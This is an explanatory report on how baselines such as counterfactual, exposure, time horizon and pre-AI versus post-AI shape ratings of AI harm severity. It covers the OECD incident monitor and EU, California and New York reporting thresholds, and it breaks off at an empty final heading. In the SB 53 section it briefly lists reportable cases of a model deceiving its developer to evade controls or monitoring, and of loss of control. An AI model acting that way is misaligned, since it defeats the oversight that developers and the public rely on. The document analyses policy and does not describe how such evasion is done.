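# Choosing baselines for judging the severity of AI harms

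## What it means to measure a harm against a baseline

Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) include a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, and a criminal using a language model to write the code for a cyberattack. Governments, AI companies, insurers and researchers rate such harms by severity, meaning how bad a harm is if it happens. The rating can affect whether a company has to report an incident, hold back a model or pay a claim. To rate severity, assessors have to compare the harm with some other state of affairs, called the baseline. Two careful assessors who pick different baselines can disagree about whether the same injuries are grave or trivial.

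### Severity and probability

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes severity scales measured in deaths, injuries or money, and keeps them separate from likelihood scales.

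The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this total "expected risk" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected risk as one certain death, but is a million times worse when rated by severity alone. Gasiola and colleagues regard this as a limitation of expected risk, since a rare but extreme harm can be rated as minimal. They read the AI Act as taking a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor judges first how bad a use of AI could be and then how likely the harm is.

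Severity and probability are hard to separate in practice, because someone has to decide what counts as one event. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million leads to an injury, and people hold 10 million conversations with the chatbot each year. The probability of injury is 0.0001 per cent per conversation, but the probability of at least one injury during the year is above 99.99 per cent, and the expected number is ten. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly, though their combined effect may be serious. A company that wants a low rating has a reason to count by the conversation, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" by firms that choose whichever interpretation suits them.

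### The counterfactual, the affected population and the time horizon

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system, model or event in question. Nobody can observe it, so every figure for it is an estimate. Lawyers use the counterfactual in the but-for test, in which they ask whether the harm would have occurred without the supposed cause. If a patient falls ill after taking a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, but would have found and followed the same advice on a website, the chatbot was not a but-for cause of the illness. Some philosophers define harm by the same comparison. On their "counterfactual comparative" account, a decision harms someone if and only if she would have fared better without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives this account a mathematical form.

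The affected population is the people or organisations whose losses the assessor counts. A company might count only its customers, and a national regulator only its country's residents. The affected population differs from exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Exposure can be counted in people, conversations, miles or other units, and it includes every case in which something could have gone wrong, even if nothing did.

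The time horizon is the period over which the assessor counts or forecasts harm. A short horizon makes sudden accidents look large next to injuries that continue for decades.

Official and scholarly definitions make some of these choices explicit and omit others. An earlier draft of the AI Act, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined "significant risk" partly by how long the effects last and whether they fall on one person, many people or a particular group. The final Article 3 has no such definition. Mengesha and colleagues ask anyone monitoring AI incidents to fill in a template: how many harmful events occur, among which subjects, with what opportunity for harm, and in what period? The template specifies the population and time frame but not the counterfactual, which the medical template that inspired it includes as the "comparison". Mengesha and colleagues instead compare one period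 with the next.

### Four measures and an example

Four quantities cover most of what assessors report:

- Absolute harm is H, all the harm on record, with nothing subtracted for what would have happened anyway.
- Net harm is H − H₀, where H₀ is the harm the assessor would expect without the AI.
- Harm per unit of exposure is H/E, where E is the number of people or occasions exposed.
- Harm over T years is H(1) + H(2) + … + H(T), and subtracting each year's H₀ turns it into a net figure.

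Three invented cases show how far these can diverge. Assume that every injury is equally bad.

Harm A comes from a chatbot with 10 million users. It gives wrong advice about a medicine, and 1,000 people fall ill once. Without the chatbot, 900 of them would have followed the same advice from a website. Harm B comes from the software in a new infusion pump, which overdoses 300 of 1,000 patients once. The old pump would have overdosed none of them. Harm C comes from a program that sets overly demanding shifts for 10,000 warehouse workers. It injures 50 of them a year for 20 years, and none would have suffered the injury under the old rota.

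| Measure | Harm A | Harm B | Harm C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute harm, first year (H) | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | A |
| Net harm, first year (H − H₀) | 100 | 300 | 50 | B |
| Harm per person exposed, first year (H/E) | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10 | 1 in 200 | B |
| Net harm over 20 years | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | C |

Any of the three can rank worst, even with no dispute about who was hurt. The rankings are also sensitive to different assumptions. A's rank on net harm depends on the estimate that 900 people would have fallen ill anyway; if the true number were below 700, A would overtake B. C draws level with B in the sixth year and passes it in the seventh, so C ranks below B over a five-year horizon but above it over ten years. The choice of affected population matters just as much. If 250 of the 300 pump patients live abroad, all the other victims live at home, and a regulator counts only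 residents, B's net harm drops to 50 and A leads the second row with 100.

Rates depend on the unit of exposure. If each chatbot user holds 100 conversations, A's rate falls from 1 in 10,000 people to 1 in a million conversations. Older safety-critical industries have settled such units by convention. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. They also cite a British nuclear limit on the risk of death to a member of the public, which they give per plant-year.

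Some researchers divide by the baseline instead of subtracting it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. It proposes dividing people's performance with the model by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. A score of 1 means no uplift. If people could do nothing with ordinary tools, the score is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has given someone a new capability. Dividing this way would give A a score of 1.11 and both B and C infinite scores, which leaves no way to rank B against C.

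Subtraction has its own weakness, because people who escape harm cancel out people who suffer it. In A, the 900 who would have fallen ill anyway are among the 1,000 who did. But H − H₀ would also equal 100 if the chatbot had sickened 1,000 people who would otherwise have stayed healthy and spared 900 different people. On the counterfactual comparative account, the chatbot harmed 100 people in A and 1,000 in the second case. Net harm is negative when a system prevents more injuries than it causes, whereas the measure in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* cannot fall below zero.

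### Possible baselines

So far H₀ has been a single number. In practice the assessor has to say which alternative it describes, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, set out the main candidates:

- No AI: the assessor imagines people with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software, but no AI model.
- An earlier year: the assessor takes the tools of a fixed date, such as the models available in 2023.
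- A human doing the task: the assessor compares the system with a doctor, driver or other person doing the same work.
- The previous model: the developer compares a new release with its own last one.
- A competitor's model: the developer compares its model with what a rival already offers.

The chatbot in Harm A has a net harm of 100 measured against a world without AI. If a competitor's chatbot would have misled 990 of the same people, the net harm against that baseline is 10. If a pharmacist answering the same questions would have misled only 50 of them, the net harm against the pharmacist baseline is 950.

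Some of these baselines are easier to establish than others. Records exist for earlier years, but injuries in 2023 don't show how many would have occurred in 2026 without the AI, because much else will have changed. Human performance has to be measured, and *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers must do this more rigorously for comparisons between people and AI to mean much. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses whatever process the AI would replace as its baseline. It points out that the correct answers needed to score either the AI or the existing process are often missing, because outcomes arrive late or never, or cost too much to collect.

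The common name for the comparison is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. The practice is older than AI policy. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In AI, much of the later usage goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, is about models whose parameters anyone can download. It proposes six steps, in which the analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard.

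Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low in one of their two worked cases and considerable in the other. The first was the use of open models to automate the search for security flaws. Attackers had long had software for finding such flaws, and in early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search. The second was the making of sexual images of others without consent. People had long used Photoshop for this, but now anyone without expertise could do it with a model adapted to produce images of a specific person. The researchers expected such findings to change as models and defences changed.

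Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, since catastrophes are too rare to supply good data. Its drawback is that the baseline can move. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries test a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline, while many AI organisations, including companies that have written marginal risk into their safety policies, let the baseline shift. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern models, from a post-AI baseline, which already contains the most dangerous models available. If ten successive models each add 50 injuries a year to the one before, the tenth model adds 50 injuries a year measured against the post-AI baseline but 500 measured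 against the pre-AI baseline.

### Why the purpose matters

Absolute harm, rather than harm relative to the counterfactual, is the natural measure for an engineer investigating the chatbot in Harm A, because the 900 patients who would have fallen ill anyway are evidence of the same software fault as the other 100. A monitoring body also needs to know exposure, meaning how much the system is used. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count of incidents mixes people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the harm per use. A system with twice as many reports may be worse, or it may only have twice as many users.

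Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change, which means measuring net harm against a world in which the developer withholds the model. Net harm alone is not enough to make the decision, and Kapoor and colleagues say their framework offers no way to weigh added risk against added benefit. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and rejects the comparison as an excuse, arguing that a laboratory with a 1 per cent monthly chance of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. A commenter gives an example in which each of three developers has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome and has a 10 per cent chance of having made its AI safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with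 two, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points.

Courts that compensate victims have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the cancer. No single mine passes the but-for test, because exposure at the other four would still have caused the cancer. Net harm is therefore zero for every company, even though the worker is dying. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the test in such cases and hold each company liable. Harm A poses a different difficulty. The chatbot made the difference for 100 of the 1,000 patients, but if nobody can tell which 100, each patient has only a 10 per cent chance of being one of them. A court that requires each claimant to show that the chatbot more likely than not made the difference would compensate no one.

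A government or charity with a limited budget also needs to know where its effort would prevent the most harm. Harm per person exposed can mislead, because B's rate of 3 in 10 applies to only 1,000 patients. Net harm over a long period is a better measure for this purpose, and it ranks C highest. (Demographers make a similar subtraction when they count excess deaths after a disaster.) But by the end of the first year, only 50 of C's 1,000 injuries have happened. The other 950 are forecast on the assumption that nobody fixes the scheduling program.

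## How the OECD monitor grades AI incidents

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is a public record of harm from AI. In early December 2026, it contained about 19,660 entries drawn from news reports. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries, has written definitions for grading AI incidents and a standard form for reporting them. Its grades measure absolute harm, except the highest, disaster, which depends on how well the affected community can cope.

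### The five grades

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed five grades after the OECD reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The table paraphrases their definitions and gives the baseline each implies.

| Grade | What qualifies | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident | The present, before any harm; no minimum probability or time limit |
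| Serious hazard | It could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster | As for a hazard |
| Incident | It "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights | No harm at all; nothing subtracted for what would have happened anyway |
| Serious incident | It leads to a death, serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, or a serious form of the other harms | As for an incident |
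| Disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | The community's own resources |

The OECD defines harm broadly. Health includes mental health, and property includes money and a company's reputation. The definition covers deliberate misuse and harm caused before release, such as by training a model on copyrighted text. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards.

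Under the OECD's wording, all 1,000 illnesses in Harm A count, including the 900 that would have happened without the chatbot. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions for describing harm, including its reversibility, geographic scale and timeframe, but none is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A lawyer might still read a but-for test into "leads to" and deny that the chatbot led to the 900 illnesses. The grade would not change, because the other 100 illnesses would still be an incident.

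Since the grades contain no numbers, subtracting a baseline changes them only when it removes all the harm, or all the harm that made an incident serious. Suppose errors by a hospital's triage software kill one patient a year, and errors by the nurses it replaced killed ten. The one death is a serious incident, and the nine deaths avoided each year don't affect its grade.

The lack of numbers also makes each grade very wide. One death and 10,000 deaths are both serious incidents unless they disrupt a community. A serious hazard could be a fault that might kill one patient or a technology that might kill everyone. The word "plausibly" is the only guide to how likely either has to be.

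Perset and Aranda leave the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction, although they aligned their definition with the wording then proposed for the EU's AI Act. They note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which is why the definitions cover a "series of events". They give no rule for when to combine incidents, so an assessor could record the warehouse injuries in Harm C as 1,000 separate incidents, as 20 annual ones or as one serious incident.

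### Capacity to cope

The OECD took its idea of a disaster from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). UNDRR's definition requires a serious disruption of a community or society, at any scale, that leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. Only an accompanying note mentions that the effects "may test or exceed" a community's capacity to cope and so may require outside help. The OECD moved those words, including "may", into its own definition. Read literally, that definition would cover almost any serious incident that disrupts a community. It makes more sense to read it as requiring some real strain on the community's resources.

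Under UNDRR's definition of capacity, those resources include money, infrastructure, institutions, knowledge, social relationships and leadership. Equal losses can therefore receive different grades in rich and poor places.

Suppose the same faulty AI software shuts down the power grid in two hypothetical cities of the same size, killing 40 people and causing $50 million in damage in each. The damage equals 1 per cent of the richer city's $5 billion annual budget and 83 per cent of the poorer city's $60 million budget. The richer city also has hospital generators and spare beds, while the poorer city has one hospital and no generators. The outage is a serious incident in the richer city, which copes alone, but a disaster in the poorer city, which needs outside help.

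This is the right distinction for a relief agency deciding where to send generators. It doesn't help an engineer decide how urgently to repair the software, because the fault and the deaths are the same in both cities. The grade also doesn't work well for comparing the safety of AI systems, since a city that buys generators lowers the grade of the next failure without making the software safer.

The grade also depends on which community the assessor considers. If the poorer city belongs to a wealthy country, the national government could easily pay for the damage, and an assessor who looks at the whole country might grade the harm as only a serious incident. Perset and Aranda define a community as people who live in the same place or share a characteristic or activity, which could mean a nation, a neighbourhood or the deaf users of a captioning service. Smaller communities usually have fewer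 resources, so an assessor who considers a smaller one is more likely to grade the same harm as a disaster.

### The reporting form

The OECD next designed a form that governments could share. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 items from four existing systems, including the OECD's monitor and its portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which ten appeared in at least three of the four systems and the other 19 filled gaps.

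Only seven items are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- the AI system's link to the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, using the five grades or "other"
- the type of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic

The numbers of deaths, injuries and people affected are optional, as are the economic losses and even the date and country. The breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, is also optional.

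If one medical chatbot contributes to the death of one of 20 patients in a pilot, and another contributes to the death of one of its 20 million users, both could be reported as "serious incident" and "physical" with the optional items left blank, even though the death rates differ by a factor of a million. Filling in the breadth of deployment would help, but an analyst needs the number of users to correct for exposure, and "widespread" is a poor substitute for it.

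The form includes the disaster grade, so it is odd that the country is optional. Without knowing which community was affected, nobody can check whether it could cope. A careful submitter would name the community in the description, but the form does not require it.

Anyone can submit a report, including a victim, a regulator or an employee of the company that built the system, and the submitter chooses the grade. An employee may prefer "incident" to "serious incident", but submitters have to give their affiliation and their relation to the incident, so readers can allow for this.

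Submitters also have to choose from a list of possible links between the system and the harm:

- **Direct cause:** the system's malfunction or wrong output is the main reason for the incident, as when a self-driving car misreads a signal and crashes.
- **Contributing factor:** the system plays a secondary part, as when traffic software adds to congestion during an emergency.
- **Failure to act:** the system misses something it was supposed to catch, as when a fraud detector overlooks suspicious payments.
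- **Overreliance and intentional misuse:** a doctor accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool, or someone uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent.
- **Human error:** a developer, operator or user makes a mistake, such as training a model on flawed data.
- **Failure to comply with legal frameworks:** the system works as intended but breaks a law, for example on privacy.

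Submitters can select several links between the AI system and the harm, or add their own. Their answers describe how the system was involved, but not how much harm it added. If traffic software was one of five causes of a fatal delay, the death still counts as a serious incident, and its severity is not reduced because there were four other causes.

Some of the links also imply different baselines. Thieves could have stolen the same money if the bank had no fraud detector, so the detector's failure added no harm compared with a world without AI, and the detector may have prevented other thefts. The loss counts as an AI incident only when compared with a detector that works as it should. Perset and colleagues give another example under human error, in which a self-driving car changes lanes to avoid a collision and the driver, unaware of the danger, stops it. The same driver might well have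 crashed in an ordinary car too. A total of such reports therefore mixes harm that AI caused with harm that it failed to prevent.

### From news story to entry

The OECD is still developing a process for the public to submit reports to the monitor. For now the entries come from the press. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure it has used since November 2024:

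1. **Finding events.** Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's software retrieves the events tagged with concepts such as artificial intelligence, facial recognition or self-driving car.
2. **Classifying events.** A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filters out events that look irrelevant from their summaries. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
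3. **Classifying articles.** The same models classify each article from its text, and the most common label becomes the event's label. If the models first labelled an event an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
4. **Adding details.** Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm, the severity and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
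5. **Grouping.** The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong with it.

The software runs every day on events that are one to four days old, and it adds new articles to an entry for up to four days after the event.

The text of the methodology page was the same on 2 December 2026 as in September 2025, but it no longer matches the monitor in every respect. The explanations attached to recent entries mention categories called "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which the page omits. The page also gives two figures for the daily output, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards. The higher figure fits the monitor's recent growth. The OECD's total stood at about 18,935 when the newest entry dated from 10 November 2026, and it rose by about 725 over the next 25 days, or 29 a day. (The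 OECD has also been relabelling entries from before November 2024, which could affect the total.)

#### Whose harm the monitor counts

The first step limits the affected population to people whose injuries make the news. A patient who never learns that software chose the wrong dose will not appear. The 50 warehouse workers in Harm C would also be missing in most years, because injuries spread throughout the year give reporters no obvious event to cover. The OECD acknowledges that its entries are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards, and its post introducing the monitor called media reports "only the tip of the iceberg".

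A larger sample alone would not solve this, because the press does not choose its stories at random. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the monitor for US entries from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers among those affected, and found 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. These tended to concentrate in arts and entertainment. Ledford points out that the Hollywood strikes attracted heavy coverage regardless of how much AI harm workers in that industry faced. About 35 per cent of the worker entries described future threats, compared with 25 per cent in the monitor as a whole. Ledford's data predate the current procedure, but the monitor still depends on the press. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage also differs between countries and political camps.

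Under the majority rule, press coverage also influences how an event is graded. Suppose a chatbot's advice puts one person in hospital. One local paper reports the injury, while nine national outlets report a regulator's warning that the chatbot could hurt others. If Event Registry groups the ten articles together, the monitor classes the event as a hazard, even though the chatbot's advice has already hurt someone.

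Of the twenty newest entries on 5 December 2026, twelve were hazards and eight were incidents. Five of the hazards arose from fears that AI would break encryption: one about a fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, one about web browsers dropping an encryption standard, one about the cost to banks of upgrading, and two about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The grouping step had failed to merge the two Bitcoin entries. Investors had already lost money in that sell-off, and the OECD's definition of harm to property includes financial harm. The model still labelled both entries hazards because it based the label on whether encryption had been breached.

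Incident labels can be doubtful too. In Taiwan, a scammer used AI-generated images to ask an 81-year-old man for money, but bank staff and police stopped the payment. The model labeled the event an incident, although its explanation described the harm as "narrowly averted" and the 2024 definitions classify a near miss as a hazard.

The entries that visitors read show the type of harm but not its severity, although the methodology page lists severity among the details that o3-mini supplies. Perset and colleagues described the monitor's severity field as mostly about physical harm, with values such as hazard, injury and death. The entries therefore use only two grades, incident and hazard, instead of five. Incidents include a South Korean student's use of a hidden camera and AI to cheat in exams, and AI-assisted fraud in Brazil with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Hazards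 include an investor's warning of human extinction and Tesla's plan to make its cars drive themselves worldwide by 2027.

#### How long the monitor keeps counting

The OECD generates an entry's summary and details when it adds the entry, so the time horizon is usually a few days. If a driverless bus crashes on a Monday and injures 12 people, the software might add the crash on Tuesday and list the harm as injury. If two passengers die the following week, the crash becomes a serious incident under the OECD's definitions, but the entry still lists only injuries. Articles about the deaths would arrive after the four-day window, and the OECD warns that such late articles are likely to end up as a separate event, which would leave two incomplete entries for the same crash.

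The choice of three articles can have a similar effect. The most accurate casualty figures may come from a small local paper, but the monitor's software gives priority to highly ranked outlets. Early reports also tend to cover visible injuries better than causes, and investigators may need months to establish whether the bus's software was at fault.

The OECD uses a short window to catch the peak of press coverage while giving Event Registry time to group the articles. This works tolerably for crashes and scams but badly when a benefits agency's software wrongly rejects claims for years, because the first report may describe a handful of families and the full number may emerge only in court. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would extend the period over which it judges an incident's severity if it used them to revise existing entries rather than create new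 ones.

### What the counts can show

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. It finds that some shares are rising, some are falling and others fluctuate. The OECD presents the results as evidence of which risks are gaining or losing visibility relative to others, and the shares can show only this relative change. If privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 entries in one year and 150 of 3,000 in the next, its share falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent even though the number of privacy entries grows by half.

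The OECD also divides its total number of incidents by the number of news events about AI. At a conference in Singapore in January 2026, the OECD team reported that the number of incidents was rising but the rate per AI news event was stable. By December, the OECD stated on the monitor's front page that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news.

A fall in the monitor's rate doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because the rate compares incidents with the volume of AI news rather than with how much people use AI. Suppose that AI use and reported incidents both double, while AI news triples because companies launch more products. The rate would fall by a third, even though each use of AI is as dangerous as before and twice as many people are being harmed.

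### Whether a simple grade is enough

The best argument for the OECD's approach is that most people who witness a harm can't answer harder questions. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who sent 830,000 euros to scammers who used AI-generated images and videos to pose as Brad Pitt. She could describe what happened and how much she lost, but she could hardly estimate the chance that the scammers would have fooled her with ordinary photographs. A form that required an answer would collect guesses or drive victims away.

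A counterfactual question would also let companies play down harm. A developer that could subtract the harm that "would have happened anyway" would have an incentive to overestimate it, and outsiders would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. Counting absolute harm avoids this dispute, at least when an incident is first reported.

Inclusive reporting also helps engineers, who can learn as much from the scam that the Taiwanese bank stopped as from one that succeeded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers near-miss reports and voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. The OECD adds that a common form would let countries compare incidents and spot dangerous AI systems sooner, and that aligning national reporting systems after they diverge would be expensive.

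These are good reasons to accept reports with few details, but much weaker reasons to rank harms by the resulting grades. If one country calls a broken arm serious and another reserves the word for permanent disability, the total of their serious incidents has no clear meaning. Blanks in the optional items are also unlikely to be random. Victims are easier to count after a bus crash than after years of biased hiring, so sudden accidents will probably be overrepresented among the reports with figures.

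The OECD could keep the simple grade and still fix part of this problem. Perset and colleagues let other organisations that adopt the form make more items mandatory. A national regulator could accept a victim's short report on the first day, then require the company to supply the number of users and the known deaths and injuries within a month, and to revise both figures after a year. The company usually has usage records that the victim lacks. An investigator with no stake in the answer could later assess what would have happened without the system.

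## Reporting thresholds in European, California and New York law

The OECD's form is voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York require some AI companies to report serious harm. In the EU, one death is enough to require a report. In California and New York, the main threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

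| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the largest models | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| How much harm | One death or serious harm to one person's health; serious harm to property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage; one bodily injury after theft of a model or loss of control | As in California |
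| Causal wording | "directly or indirectly leads to" | "materially contribute to" | As in California |
| Adding harms together | No general rule | Only within "a single incident" | As in California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
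| In force | Disputed: August 2026 or December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The European threshold

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and safety-critical products. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The deadlines in the table are the latest permitted dates, and a provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

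Like the OECD's definition, this one counts absolute harm. Article 73 does not let a provider subtract the mistakes a human would have made instead. The limit to high-risk systems puts far more harm outside the reporting duty. Of the three invented harms in the first section, only Harm C, the warehouse scheduling program, clearly falls under the full duty, because the Act lists work-allocation software as a high-risk use. Each serious injury would be reportable on its own. The infusion pump in Harm B is a medical device, and Article 73 requires reports about such devices only for breaches of fundamental-rights law, leaving the overdoses to the EU's separate rules on devices. The general-purpose chatbot in Harm A is probably not high-risk.

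The duty's start date is also unclear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation left Article 73's start date unchanged at 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) therefore lists the reporting duty as in force, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. The later dates are probably right in practice, because a duty to report on high-risk systems has little to apply to until the rules defining those systems apply.

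Even then, the Act will exempt most systems already on the market unless their makers significantly change the design. (Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) If the warehouse in Harm C bought its program in 2026 and the maker never redesigned it, none of the 1,000 injuries over 20 years would be reportable.

The European Union also changed its rules so that a company whose high-risk system runs on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* consultation (2025) offered draft guidance on the definitions, with practical examples and a reporting template.

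### Fifty casualties in California and New York

California's law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output, and death or bodily injury results.
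- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition also requires the harm to arise from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

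The thresholds produce uneven results. A developer must report a loss of control over a model that leaves one person with a broken wrist. On the natural reading, it need not report a terrorist attack that kills 50 people with a chemical weapon built with a model's expert help, because the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The limits on casualties and property damage imply a dollar value per casualty, but the law does not add the two kinds of harm together, so an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property crosses neither limit. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

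An earlier draft set the number at more than 100 people. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft would have counted the harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later lowered the number to more than 50 but kept only "single incident". A single attack with 60 victims now meets the threshold, but a campaign of ten attacks that kill 20 people each may not, although the draft would have counted it as 200 deaths.

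New York's definitions now match California's almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the threshold in the version passed in 2025 as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion. That version also had a narrower causal test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to *California's SB 53*. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours, which begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so.

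"Materially contribute" appears looser than the but-for test. Suppose attackers get the same help from two companies' models, and either would have been enough. Neither model passes the but-for test, just as no single mine did in the asbestos case, but both arguably made a material contribution. Neither state defines the phrase, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much help is material.

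### A pre-AI baseline written into law

Both states exclude three things from catastrophic risk. One is lawful activity by the federal government. Another is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The third is information that anyone can already find in "a substantially similar form" and "from a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.)

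The words "other than a foundation model" create a pre-AI baseline. Suppose a model explains how to grow a pathogen, and someone uses the explanation to kill 60 people. If a library book contains much the same instructions, the exclusion applies and the developer doesn't have to report the incident. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot, though it would under a post-AI baseline.

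This baseline works differently from the subtraction H − H₀, which leaves a net harm of 100 in Harm A. If California's exclusion covered medical advice, it would exclude all 1,000 illnesses because a website gave the same bad advice, even though 100 of the patients would never have found that website. The exclusion depends on whether the information was accessible, but a model may be dangerous because it finds and explains public information that a novice could not have put together. A regulator could argue that a tailored answer is not "substantially similar" to facts scattered over 30 papers, and may well succeed, but the statute does not settle the question.

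The statute also doesn't set a year for the baseline. If someone posts a model's answer on a public website, a developer might argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model. Accepting that argument would let the baseline drift towards a post-AI one. The exclusion covers only information, so a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack unsupervised can't invoke it by arguing that human criminals would have broken in anyway.

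### A test on ten incidents

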